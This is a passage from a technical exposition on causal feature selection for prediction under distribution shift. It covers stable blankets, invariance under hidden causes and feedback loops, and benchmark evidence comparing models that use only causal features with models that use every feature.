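The following example shows why we strike V5 even though no environment changes how it arises. Suppose clerks copy the readings of the unreliable meter X2 into a database, with some typing errors, so that X4 = X2 + ε4, where ε4 has variance 1. Clerks in every hospital make errors at the same rate, so E has no arrow into X4. But X4 equals Y + c + ε2 + ε4, so it contains the calibration error c.

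A model trained on X1, X3 and X4 without shifts gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its risk is 0.4 + 0.04c², compared with 0.5 for a model that uses only X1 and X3, so adding X4 does harm once the shift c exceeds about 1.58. The threshold for X2, the original reading, is about 1.22. X4 has a higher threshold only because it is a noisier copy and gets less weight. In the graph, X4 is a descendant of the collider X2, so using it opens the path E → X2 ← Y.

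The rule loses more predictive information when the downstream variable is also a direct effect of Y. Pills that lower blood pressure protect the heart, so the diabetes graph should arguably have an arrow from the pills to heart disease. With that arrow, heart disease is downstream of the blood-pressure diagnosis, and step 2 removes it. A clinic that diagnoses more people prescribes more pills, and fewer of its diabetic patients develop heart disease, so the absence of heart disease is weaker evidence against diabetes there. Adding the pills as a predictor does not help, because conditioning on them opens the path from E through the diagnosis. The stable blanket also loses family history, which was useful only for explaining heart disease, so only education remains.

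### Why the remaining set is invariant

The stable blanket separates E from Y. Kühne and colleagues prove this by following an arbitrary path from E and asking how it arrives at Y:

- **Through a parent of Y.** The model uses every parent of Y, and conditioning on this one blocks the path.
- **Through a forbidden child of Y.** One arrow on the path leaves E and another leaves Y, so somewhere between them two arrows must meet at a collider. The collider nearest to Y is either the forbidden child or downstream of it. The model uses neither this collider nor any of its descendants, so the path stays blocked.
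- **Through a surviving child of Y.** If the path runs on from the child along an outgoing arrow, conditioning on the child blocks it. If two arrows meet at the child, the next variable on the path is another parent of the child. It cannot be E, because then the child would be a shifting effect. The model uses this parent too, which blocks the path.

The last case shows that the children's other parents can be needed for invariance as well as for a sharper prediction. In the diabetes graph, E has no arrow into family history, so education and heart disease form a separating set without it. But populations may well differ in how common inherited heart disease is. Heart disease is weaker evidence of diabetes where the inherited form is common, unless the model includes the patient's family history. An analyst who adds a stable effect but cannot measure its other causes may therefore lose invariance.

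### The lowest risk in every environment

Many sets can be invariant, but Pfister and colleagues prove that none of them has a lower average squared error across the environments than the stable blanket. The argument is short if we assume faithfulness, which makes every invariant set a separating set. A set that contains a forbidden descendant is not a separating set, because it opens a path from E to Y through a shifting effect. An invariant set can therefore contain only survivors, and the stable blanket already holds all the information that the survivors have about Y.

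Kühne and colleagues strengthen this result. They show that in every environment, the stable blanket has a risk no higher than that of any predictor that avoids the forbidden descendants, whatever the predictor's form and whether or not its variables are an invariant set. By the same argument about paths, all the variables left after excluding the forbidden descendants together separate E from Y, so the best prediction from them follows the same rule in every environment. Variables outside the stable blanket add nothing to that prediction, so the rule uses only the stable blanket. The result holds for squared error and for any other loss under which the mean is the uniquely best prediction, such as the log loss for probabilities.

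The parents of Y are always survivors, so a predictor based on them has no lower risk than one based on the stable blanket in any environment, however extreme. This is the main argument for adding stable effects. Someone who accepts the graph and cares only about accuracy gains nothing in any environment by dropping a stable effect.

The stable blanket can lose the parents' advantage of constant risk. Suppose that the X3 meter works only for patients with a positive diet score and otherwise shows random numbers. Predicting from X1 alone has a risk of 1 in every hospital. Adding X3 lowers the risk to 1/2 in a hospital where every patient has a positive score, and leaves it at 1 where none does. The stable blanket's risk therefore varies, but it never exceeds the risk of the parents.

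The theorem also concerns the true conditional mean, which analysts have to estimate from limited data. In a nonlinear simulation with fitted models, Kühne and colleagues found that the errors of both the stable blanket and the parents rose slightly as the interventions grew stronger. The rise for the parents came entirely from errors in the fitted function, while the rise for the stable blanket came mostly from a true risk that varied between environments. The stable blanket still had the lower error throughout.

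### The best worst case among all predictors

Neither result covers predictors that use forbidden descendants. These can predict better, as the predictor with all three variables does in the toy model when nothing shifts. Theorem 5 of Kühne and colleagues gives two assumptions, either of which is enough to ensure that no predictor of any kind has a smaller worst-case risk than the stable blanket.

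- **A1.** For every possible environment there is another possible one in which the variables of the stable blanket have the same distribution, but the forbidden descendants carry no information about Y beyond what the survivors carry.
- **A2.** Every child of Y that lies downstream of a shifting effect is itself a shifting effect. Also, for every possible environment there is another that differs only in that all the shifting effects are pure noise, unrelated to anything else.

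A2 implies A1 and is easier to check. Both require only that such environments are possible, and they may be very rare.

The proof compares an arbitrary predictor f with the stable blanket:

1. Pick any environment e, and let e′ be the matching environment in which the forbidden descendants are useless.
2. In e′, the best prediction from all the variables is the prediction of the stable blanket. The risk of f in e′ is therefore at least that of the stable blanket in e′.
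3. The stable blanket has the same risk in e′ as in e, because its variables have the same distribution in both and so does Y given those variables.
4. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least the risk of the stable blanket in e. This is true for every e, including the one where the stable blanket does worst.

Suppose the X2 meter in one hospital breaks and shows random numbers with the same mean and variance as in training, while X3 keeps working. The risk of the model with X1 and X3 stays at 1/2, but the risk of the model with all three variables rises to 1. Any predictor that gains accuracy from X2 elsewhere must lose some accuracy in this hospital.

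The causes-only argument has the same structure, but it needs an environment in which all the predictors are unrelated to the other influences on Y. Theorem 5 needs only an environment in which the shifting effects lose their relationship to Y. Because it compares all prediction rules over the same class of environments, it also gives a reason to prefer X1 with X3 to X1 alone, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem did not.

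The assumptions can fail in ordinary cases. Kühne and colleagues point out that if environments differ only by limited shifts, the forbidden descendants may be informative in all of them. If the shift in X2 never exceeds 1, the model with all three variables has a risk of at most 0.44 in every environment, which is below 0.50. Kühne and colleagues consider A2 plausible for a health outcome whose effects are sensor readings or patients' questionnaire answers, as long as changing one does not affect the others. The graph condition in A2 also matters. When heart disease depends on the pills, it is an untouched effect downstream of a shifting one, and it can still hold usable information.

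A1 does not have to hold exactly, as long as possible environments come as close as we like to making the forbidden descendants useless. If we add noise of variance s to X2, the best possible predictor, which knows about the extra noise, has a risk of 1/(2 + 1/(1 + s)), or 0.476 for s = 9 and 0.498 for s = 99. If s has no upper limit, predicting from X1 and X3 gives the lowest worst-case risk.

### Mistakes in the graph

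Supporters of using only the causes object that a model with ten effects relies on eleven mechanisms. The analyst does not have to trust all ten effects, however. If the analyst draws an arrow from E into an effect that is in fact stable, Step 2 removes the effect unnecessarily and the model loses some accuracy. The resulting set still separates E from Y, because a set that blocks every path in a graph with too many arrows also blocks every path in the true graph. Leaving out an arrow that exists, by contrast, can make the risk unlimited. An analyst in doubt should therefore draw the arrow, although doing so for every effect leads back to using only the causes.

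Interventions can also add arrows to the graph after training. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same when an intervention makes a shifting variable depend on new inputs, as long as none of these inputs is Y or a forbidden descendant and the graph still has no loops. In their running example, V4 can start to depend on V1 and V3 without changing the stable blanket.

The problem is more serious when a variable starts to depend on Y. Suppose clinics differ in how often they prescribe statins, drugs that reduce heart disease, but at first decide by age alone. Statins are then another parent of heart disease and belong in the stable blanket. If clinics later begin to prescribe statins because patients have diabetes, statins become a shifting effect of diabetes, with heart disease downstream. The old stable blanket is then no longer invariant, and the analyst could not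 have foreseen this from the old data.

### Hidden common causes

So far, the data have included every variable that influences two or more others. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the theory to graphs where some of these variables are missing from the data. The double-headed arrow in A ↔ B means that a hidden variable influences both A and B. On a path, it counts as an arrowhead at both ends.

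A hidden cause can make a variable useful for predicting Y even if the variable is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. In the light-tunnel experiment, published information about the device suggests that each sensor reading depends on the colour settings of the lamp and not on the other sensors. Kühne and colleagues tested this and rejected it in most of the training environments. They suspect a hidden influence on all the sensors, such as background light. Such an influence would add the two sensors in the middle of the tunnel to the stable blanket, which would otherwise contain only the colour settings. The predictor that also used these two sensors had a lower error than the one that used only the colour settings, and interventions on the last two sensors hardly changed the error of either.

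The *district* of a variable is the variable itself and everything connected to it by a chain of double-headed arrows. With hidden causes, the Markov blanket of Y consists of Y's district, the districts of Y's children, and the parents of every variable in those districts. Whole districts belong in the blanket because of the collider rule. In A ↔ B ↔ Y, for example, B is informative about Y, and conditioning on B makes A informative too.

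Hidden causes also create problems for people who use only the causes. Consider this chain:

E → school funding → education → income → diabetes

Suppose childhood health, which nobody recorded, affects both education and diabetes, and income is the only recorded parent of diabetes. Education is a collider on the path E → school funding → education ↔ diabetes, and income is a descendant of education. Conditioning on income therefore opens the path, so income alone is not invariant. Adding school funding, an indirect cause of diabetes, blocks the path again. Kühne and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that the parents may fail to be invariant when there are hidden variables.

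Sometimes no set of predictors gives stable predictions across environments. If the graph contains E → education → diabetes and education ↔ diabetes, leaving out education keeps the first path open, and including it opens the path E → education ↔ diabetes. This could easily be true of the simplified diabetes graph, since childhood health plausibly affects both education and diabetes.

Suppose X = δ + H + ε1 and Y = X + H + ε2, where H is hidden, δ is a shift that depends on the environment, and H and the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression trained at δ = 0 predicts 1.5X, and its risk is 1.5 + δ²/4. Predicting without X is worse, with a risk of 6 + δ². But the causal function, whose prediction for Y is X, has a risk of 2 whatever δ is. Christiansen and colleagues recommend an instrument in this situation, and the environment can serve as one because it affects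 Y only through X.

### When the graph does not determine the best set

For graphs with hidden causes, Xiang looks for paths that run from E through a chain of double-headed arrows and then reach Y, either through one more such arrow or through a child of Y. Every variable between E and Y on such a path is a collider in Y's Markov blanket, so conditioning on the blanket leaves the path open. To block it, the analyst must leave out at least one collider and everything downstream of it. That collider must have no directed path to Y and no ordinary arrow into its neighbours on the path. After doing this for each path, the analyst computes Y's Markov blanket among the remaining variables, which Xiang calls a *stable frontier*.

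A separating set exists exactly when each of these paths contains an eligible collider. Xiang proves that every separating set must leave out such a collider on each path, and Kühne and colleagues prove that the construction gives a separating set whenever every path has one. In the diabetes example, no separating set exists. The only variable between E and diabetes on the path E → education ↔ diabetes is education, which is not eligible because it has an arrow into diabetes.

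This construction can be done in only one way when there are no hidden variables, and it gives the usual stable blanket. When there are hidden variables, a path may have several eligible colliders, and the choice among them can change the frontier. In one of Xiang's examples, with eight predictors, one choice gives a frontier of five variables and another gives a frontier of four, with only two variables in common. If one invariant set contains another, the larger set is at least as good in every environment, because it has more information and its rule is correct everywhere. If neither contains the other, the graph may not determine which is better.

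Kühne and colleagues show this with a model of three predictors:

- Y = εY
- Z1 = aY + ε1
- Z2 = δ + ε2
- Z3 = Z2 + ε3

The shift δ depends on the environment. Every noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. Hidden causes give the pairs (ε1, ε2) and (εY, ε3) a covariance of 1/2 each. The troublesome path is E → Z2 ↔ Z1 ← Y, and both Z1 and Z2 are eligible colliders.

Removing Z2 also removes Z3, which is downstream of Z2, and leaves {Z1}. The best prediction is then aZ1/(1 + a²), with a risk of 1/(1 + a²). Removing Z1 instead leaves {Z2, Z3}. Z2 alone is uninformative about Y, and Z3 alone is informative but not invariant, because it contains the shift δ. Their difference, Z3 − Z2, equals ε3, which is related to Y through the hidden cause and does not shift. The best prediction is half of this difference, with a risk of 3/4.

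| Strength a | Risk of {Z1} | Risk of {Z2, Z3} | Risk using Z1 and the difference Z3 − Z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

{Z1} predicts better when a is above about 0.58, and {Z2, Z3} predicts better when a is below it. The graph is the same in both cases, so it can't tell an analyst which set to choose. Xiang suggests striking the eligible colliders farthest from Y, because this usually keeps more variables. Here that means striking Z2, which leaves only Z1 and is the worse choice when a is small. Each set has the same risk in every environment, so an analyst can compare the two using data from a single environment.

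Combining the two sets does not give a stable predictor. A linear regression on all three variables, trained at δ = 0 with a = 2, has a risk of 0.15 + 0.04δ², which is worse than {Z1} alone once the shift exceeds about 1.12. The regression also uses Z2 as a clue to the noise in Z1, and a shift in Z2 makes the clue misleading. But Kühne and colleagues note that a predictor can use Z1 together with the difference Z3 − Z2, which does not contain δ. This predictor is better than either set for every a other than 0, as the last column of the table illustrates. When there are hidden causes, choosing which variables to include is therefore not enough, because a combination of variables can be stable when the variables themselves are not.

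### Feedback loops

Some variables influence one another in a circle, as price and supply do in a market. Xiang treats variables that can all reach one another along arrows as a single unit. This is necessary because conditioning on one variable in a loop does not generally stop information from flowing around it. A variable several steps away from Y on the same loop can therefore belong in the Markov blanket.

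The three steps for building the stable blanket still apply, with loops in place of single variables. If E acts on any member of a loop that contains a child of Y, the analyst removes the whole loop and everything downstream of it. The stable blanket then consists of the other members of Y's loop, the remaining loops that contain children of Y, and the parents of all these loops. In one of Xiang's examples, which has ten predictors, the Markov blanket has eight variables, but the stable blanket has only three because E acts on one loop. If there are no hidden variables, the stable blanket is again unique.

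The theory requires that E does not act on Y's loop, and that the equations in each loop have exactly one solution. If there are hidden causes as well as loops, E must also not act on any variable connected to Y by a chain of loops and double-headed arrows. These conditions are hard to meet in medicine. For example, obesity, diabetes and insulin therapy form a loop because the therapy can cause weight gain. Populations differ in diet, and clinics differ in how readily they prescribe insulin, so E acts on the loop. Dated records can help, because a person's weight before the diabetes began cannot be a result of insulin therapy for it.

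## The case for using every feature

Analysts rarely have the causal knowledge needed to use only the causes of an outcome, or the causes plus its stable effects. Using every feature requires no such knowledge, but no theorem supports it in general, so the case for it rests mainly on experiments, especially those of Nastl and Hardt.

### Sixteen tasks

All 16 tasks are yes-or-no predictions from tables of data about people or, in one case, colleges. Nastl and Hardt took 14 from Gardner and colleagues' benchmark and two from earlier work on US surveys of medical spending and income. In each task, the model is trained on one population and tested on another. For example, the voting model is trained on three regions of the US and tested on the South, and the model of hospital deaths is trained on patients with private insurance, Medicaid and other cover and tested on patients with Medicare.

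The researchers sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from an intensive care doctor. Their strict test for causes can exclude real ones, so they also defined a larger set of *arguably causal* features. This set includes the strict causes, features that influence the outcome but may also be influenced by it, and features that may plausibly influence it.

For each set of features, the researchers trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 where the data included at least two large enough training populations. These included boosted decision trees, several neural networks, methods designed for robustness, and methods that look for invariant relationships, such as invariant risk minimization. For each kind, they tried 50 training configurations and chose among them by accuracy on held-out cases from the training population, so the test population played no part in the tuning.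 They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 for the robustness checks.

### All features against the causes

Models using every feature predicted better than models using only the strict causes in all 16 new populations and in the training populations, up to error bars. Models using the arguably causal features also beat those using only the strict causes in all 16 new populations. In 7 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the training population to the new one with all features than with the strict causes. The strict causes had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where their model predicted the more common answer for everybody.

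Models with the strict causes did little more than that in 7 of the 16 tasks. This makes them a weak opponent, since the argument for using only the causes assumes that the model has all the direct ones. The arguably causal features are a fairer test, and against them the advantage of using everything is much smaller. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on tasks from the same benchmark. Their average accuracies in the new populations, in percent, were:

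| Training method | Strict causes | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation (evens out error across environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Boosted trees, the best method, gained almost 7 points from adding the arguably causal features to the strict causes, and another 0.3 from adding everything else. Three of the five methods did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. Reddy and colleagues averaged over a few random training settings instead of tuning each model, so these small differences mean little. The large gap between the strict causes and the two larger feature sets agrees with Nastl and Hardt.

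Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the results. They removed single features from the causal sets, and they tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. A subset beat the full set only in ASSISTments, a task about whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online tutoring system. All the better subsets lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception does not support using only the causes. The mix of skills differs a lot between the training and test schools, so models using this feature may have had to extrapolate to skills they had rarely seen.

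### Features that are neither causes nor effects

Part of the advantage of using every feature comes from features that are not effects of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt removed features one at a time and found that accuracy in the new population fell when they left out state of residence for predicting hypertension, or the hospital for predicting sepsis. Opinions on issues such as abortion and gun control helped predict who votes. Their explanation is that such features stand in for unrecorded factors, such as local economic conditions or membership of a group with a strong sense of civic duty.

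Reddy and colleagues develop this into a theory in which hidden common causes of the features and the outcome differ between populations, so even the true causes in the data do not predict the outcome in the same way everywhere. In one of their simulations, a hidden variable U raises X and lowers Y, and its average differs between environments. Y rises with X within every environment, but a regression on X alone finds that Y falls with X. The error in new environments shrank as they added up to 20 noisy stand-ins for U. The stand-ins help because they respond to U in the same way everywhere, so the simulation supports adding stable features more than adding every feature.

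Nastl and Hardt's own tests suggest that the causes are often not invariant. On the six tasks that allowed it, they searched for sets of features given which the outcome behaves the same way in every training population. In four of the six, they found none. Both the causes-only argument and the stable blanket require such a set. The evidence is not conclusive, because some samples were large enough (more than 120,000 people for income) for the test to detect trivial differences, and the test's model may have been too simple. But social scientists would not be surprised to find that causes are not invariant. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

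### Five tasks with known effects

Nastl and Hardt identified effects of the outcome in only five tasks, 20 features in all:

| Outcome | Training population | New population | Effects among the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | eight US census divisions | New England | insurance bought directly, Medicaid, looking for work |
| Unemployment | high school diploma or more | no diploma | hours worked per week, weeks worked in the past year, worked last week |
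| Diabetes | White | all other groups | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
| High blood pressure | normal weight or under | overweight or obese | skin cancer, other cancers |
| Household income at least three times the poverty line | US citizens | non-citizens | type of living quarters, five kinds of public assistance |

Models that used only the effects of the outcome did no better than a constant guess in the training population in any of the five tasks, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population. Yet adding the effects to the causes, whether strict or arguable, improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks.

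The way accuracy is measured can explain much of this result, which the paper calls astounding. A classifier predicts yes only if the probability of yes is above one half, so a feature that moves a probability from 10% to 25% does not change the prediction. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have a risk factor for diabetes, and that 60 of those 200 have the disease, as do 40 of the other 800. As in the first of the two towns described earlier, clinics have diagnosed high blood pressure in 60% of the people with diabetes and 20% of those without.

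- Guessing that nobody has diabetes is right for 900 people.
- With the risk factor alone, the highest probability of diabetes is 30%, so the best classifier still says no to everybody.
- With the diagnosis alone, the highest probability is 25%, and the best classifier again says no to everybody.
- With both, 36 people with diabetes and 28 without it have the risk factor and the diagnosis. Their probability is 56%, so the classifier says yes to them and is right for 908 people.

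Something similar probably happens with unemployment. Only about 3% of the people in the training data are unemployed, and most adults who did not work last week may be outside the labour force. Not having worked is therefore strong evidence of unemployment, but unemployment becomes the more likely answer only when the model also has data on age or disability.

The poor results of effects alone in new populations look like the work of shifting effects. In the plots, the two bad cases appear to be high blood pressure and household income. US rules exclude many non-citizens from public assistance, so a non-citizen who receives none may still be poor. (The label "effect" is debatable for household income, because the features come from one wave of the survey and the outcome from the next. Assistance in the first wave can only be an effect of earlier poverty.)

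### When the same classifier is best everywhere

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple theoretical explanation for their results. If every population is a positive reweighting of every other, they say, the classifier with the lowest error in one has the lowest error in all of them. To see why, let P(x, y) be the share of people in the training population with features x and outcome y. Suppose that the new population has shares w(x)P(x, y), where each weight w(x) is above zero. Some kinds of people are then more common than before, but the weight cancels when we compute the probability of y given x:

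w(x)P(x, y) / w(x)P(x) = P(x, y) / P(x).

The best prediction for each kind of person is the same in both populations. The weights must be above zero so that both populations contain the same kinds of people. A model that is close to the best possible for the training population is then also close to the best for the new one, and removing features can only make it worse.

The argument needs the weight to depend only on the features. If it also depends on the outcome, the odds of yes against no for people with features x are multiplied by w(x, yes)/w(x, no). A shifting effect changes the odds in this way. In the second of the two towns, clinics diagnose high blood pressure in 5% of healthy people instead of 20%, so the odds of diabetes for someone with the diagnosis are four times as high as in the first. The strict form of the condition therefore means that all the features together are an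 invariant set, which people who worry about shifting effects doubt.

For classification, however, a weaker condition is enough. The best answer for a person stays the same unless the change in the odds moves the probability across one half. In the example with the risk factor, the classifier from the first town is also the best one in the second. There it predicts diabetes for 36 people who have it and 7 who don't, and it classifies 929 people correctly. It gives these 43 people a 56% probability of diabetes when the true figure is 84%, but this error doesn't affect its accuracy. In a third town, where clinics have diagnosed 40% of healthy people, the same classifier would predict diabetes for 56 people without it and classify only 880 correctly, fewer than the constant guess.

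A classifier's prediction can withstand a larger shift when its probability is further from 50%. If the odds of diabetes are 36 to 28, the prediction flips when cases without diabetes become 1.3 times as common relative to cases with it. If the probability of diabetes is 90%, they would have to become 9 times as common. Adding features tends to move a model's probabilities further from 50%, which partly protects its accuracy against shifts, but not the probabilities themselves.

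Accuracy also distinguishes poorly between models when one answer is much more common than the other. In the diabetes task, every set of features, even using no features, scored between about 87% and 88% in the training population and between about 82% and 84% in the new one. Nastl and Hardt got the same ranking with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies among people with and without the outcome. But both measures miss some errors that matter to a doctor who uses the predicted probability, for example to decide whom to test.

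### How strong a shift must be

To find out when predicting from the causes alone would work better than using every feature, Nastl and Hardt simulated data from a graph with a cause of the outcome, an effect, a feature that is neither, and common causes linking them. They used both linear mechanisms and random neural networks, with noise that had a standard deviation of 1. The task was to predict whether the outcome is above zero. They drew 1,000 unshifted training cases and 1,000 test cases in which they shifted one variable by between 0 and 10. They shifted the outcome, each kind of feature and each common cause in turn.

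Using every feature gave the best accuracy except when a strong shift acted only on the effect, in which case using only the causes was more accurate. In the toy model with two blood-sugar meters, using all three variables predicts whether Y is above zero with 87% accuracy when there is no shift, compared with 83% for X1 and X3 and 75% for X1 alone. A shift in X2 of about 1.2 removes the advantage over X1 and X3, and a shift of about 2.5 removes the advantage over X1 alone. These sizes are almost the same as for squared error. As the shift grows further, the model with all three variables ends up giving nearly everybody the same answer, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

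A simulation that only adds a shift to an effect leaves out the worst case, which is a link that reverses. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulated that case in a reply to Nastl and Hardt. Their outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a causal feature and r is a group of features that they call non-causal. In training, s = 1. If s is still 1 in the test data, the model with all the features predicts better, and if s = −1, the model with x alone does.

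The link must lose more than half of its strength before using r does harm. Let the noise have variance 1, let b·r have variance B, and let x and r be independent. The risk is then 1 + s²B for the model with x alone and 1 + (1 − s)²B for the full model, so the full model is better whenever s is above 1/2. At s = −1, the full model's extra risk above the noise variance is four times that of the model with x alone. The simulation shows the danger of a reversed link, but it is an odd model of an effect. Since r appears in the equation for y, the r features work as causes, and changing s changes the mechanism of the outcome.

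### Which features shifted

Machlanski and colleagues object mainly to the data. After running their experiments, Nastl and Hardt had measured how much the relation between each feature and the outcome changed between populations. Machlanski and colleagues looked at income, public health coverage and voting, three tasks where the full model beat the causal models by the largest margins. The relation changed most for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled as causes or possible causes, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden variables were involved, and that the full model predicted better because it could use stable non-causal features.

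The objection is reasonable, but these measurements support only part of it. The relation between an outcome and one of its causes, taken alone, can change because other causes differ. If New England has different industries from the rest of the country, people of the same race may earn different amounts there even though pay is determined in the same way. A large shift in a single feature therefore does not prove that its label is wrong. In the public coverage task, the features for cognitive and vision difficulties had to shift by design, because the training population has no disabilities and the new one does.

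These three tasks also provide little evidence about effects. Only the income task contains any labelled effects, and most of the other non-causal features are things like the survey year or a person's party preferences. The measure is also hard to interpret. Its values for whole tasks are 0.04 for high blood pressure, 0.10 for diabetes and more than 13 million for unemployment, which suggests that it depends heavily on how the variables are coded.

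Reddy and colleagues used a different measure, the amount of information that the environment carries about the outcome once all the features are known. It is zero if the full set of features is invariant. They found it to be above zero in all eight tasks they examined, with values around 2 in seven of them. These values cannot be right, because a yes-or-no outcome holds at most one bit of information. The chain rule for information offers a check, since it gives the same quantity from three others that the authors also estimated:

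I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E).

Here I(Y; E) is the information that the environment carries about the outcome, and the bar means "given". For diabetes the result is 0.048 + 0.032 − 0.022 = 0.058, not 2.13. Across the eight tasks it ranges from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public coverage. Any errors in the other estimates carry over to these figures, but they suggest that the full set of features is not invariant in these data, and that the departure from invariance is modest in most of the tasks. That would be consistent with the case for using every feature, though it does not separate shifting effects from hidden causes.

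In another simulation in *When Shift Happens*, Reddy and colleagues used 50 features and varied how many were causes, with the rest being effects. They compared 22 training methods. Ordinary ones, such as boosted trees, generally came closer to the best accuracy achieved in the new environments than methods designed for robustness or invariance, although no method was best everywhere. Every method had the same features, so the simulation does not show whether dropping the effects would have helped. But it is evidence against the idea that ordinary training does well on the real tasks only because they contain so few effects.

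### Data sets in which the link reverses

Critics of such benchmarks say that they rarely contain the kind of shift that makes it harmful to predict from effects. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of images for testing this, observes that popular collections do not include correlations that hold in training and reverse in testing. In a well-known collection of satellite images, for example, the test images are several years newer than the training images, which makes the task harder but does not reverse any correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, cited by Machlanski and colleagues, discuss reversal as a condition for a data set to show the benefits of causal modelling.

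Ordinary training fails, as the theory predicts, when researchers deliberately reverse the link between an effect and the label. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits with added colours that depend on the label, and researchers vary this link between versions. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests standard methods on three versions, two in which the colour agrees with the label (correlations of 90% and 80%) and one in which it disagrees (−90%). The methods had high accuracy on the first two and low accuracy on the reversed one. Adding a version with a correlation of 70% left a large gap in accuracy between the typical case and the worst one. Adding a version with −80% nearly closed the gap, because the training data could then include a reversed link. As in the toy model, training on more environments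 helped only if they contained the right kind of shift.

The same happens with clinical data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports experiments with an artificial correlation that was flipped in the test data. When the correlation was extreme, ordinary training did worse than chance. Methods designed for new environments did better, but remained far behind a model trained on data without the artificial correlation. This is a reason to drop a dangerous feature by hand if the analyst can identify it.

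Such reversals are artificial, and it is unclear how often similar ones occur naturally. Nastl and Hardt name two medical cases in which they think causal methods could help. One is a 1990s model that predicted pneumonia deaths to find patients who could safely stay at home. Asthma appeared to lower the risk because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. At home, the same patients would have been in danger. But asthma is not an effect of dying, so a rule against using effects as features would not have caught the problem. The problem was that sending these patients home would change their treatment, a direct cause of the outcome that the model did not take into account.

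The other case is closer to a shifting effect. Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on a hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its clinical records system, which altered the recorded measurements, and the models trained on raw data became much worse. Performance stayed surprisingly robust when the researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. This was a real shift in how records reflect a patient's condition, and the researchers handled it by repairing the features rather than dropping them. Nastl and Hardt's task of predicting hospital deaths uses the same database but divides patients by type of insurance, so it does not directly test the change of system.

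*CAFE* (2026) tests ways of constructing new features on US census data, under two shifts from California to other states and one from 2014 to 2018. A method that builds features from correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three shifts. This suggests that searching hard for correlations can reduce accuracy even under ordinary shifts. The result does not favour dropping effects, because the raw features were not restricted to causes.

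### Averages and worst cases

Predicting from the causes alone did not clearly beat using every feature in any of the sixteen tasks, which is good evidence about typical shifts but weak evidence about rare ones. If the tasks were independent random draws from all the moves between populations that analysts make, and using every feature did serious harm in 17% of those moves, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no harmful case in 16 draws. A 45% share would give the same chance for the five tasks with known effects. The tasks are also not independent, since four come from the same census survey and two from the same health survey.

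Whether a rare failure matters on average depends on how much the extra features help the rest of the time. If they add g points of accuracy in ordinary moves and reduce accuracy by 30 points in harmful ones, using them improves average accuracy as long as the harmful share is below g/(g + 30). In Reddy and colleagues' results for boosted trees, g is about 7 compared with using only the strict causes. The limit is then about 19%, so 16 clean results are reasonable evidence for using every feature. Compared with using the arguably causal features, g is about 0.3 and the limit is about 1%, and a benchmark of this size could not show that harmful moves are that rare.

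Nastl and Hardt agree that these results don't contradict the minimax theorem. They dispute how realistic its assumptions are, and say that supporters of causal methods bear the burden of producing real data sets where those methods succeed. That demand is fair if the aim is the best average accuracy over surveys like these. But a hospital that cannot tolerate one bad failure has reason to ask instead for proof that the effects in its model will keep the same relationship to the outcome. Splits by region, race or insurance provide little evidence about what will happen when the hospital replaces its software.

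## Whether stable effects can be found from data

To use the stable blanket, an analyst needs the causal graph, including the arrows that leave the environment, and few analysts have one. An analyst with data from several environments can instead look for predictors that had the same relationship with the outcome in every environment, and rely on those predictors in new ones.

### Testing sets of predictors

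In the basic procedure, the analyst tests, for each possible set of predictors S, whether the outcome Y given S has the same distribution in every training environment. The analyst discards the sets that fail and uses whichever remaining set predicts best. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues developed this approach for cases where nothing is known about the new environment's data.

The toy model with a diet score (X1), an unreliable meter (X2) and a reliable meter (X3) has eight possible sets of predictors. Suppose the training data come from two hospitals, and the X2 meter reads 1 too high in one and 1 too low in the other. For each set, the table lists the gap between the two hospitals' best predictions for a patient with the same measurements, and the risk of a single linear rule fitted to the pooled data.

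| Predictors | Gap between the hospitals' best predictions | Risk in the pooled training data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.00 |
| X1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| X1, X3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| X2 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| X1, X2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| X2, X3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With enough patients, only the four sets without X2 pass, and the best of them is {X1, X3}, the stable blanket. The analyst found it without knowing which variables are causes of blood sugar and which are effects. Using training risk alone, the analyst would have chosen the full set and could not have distinguished {X1, X3} from {X2, X3}.

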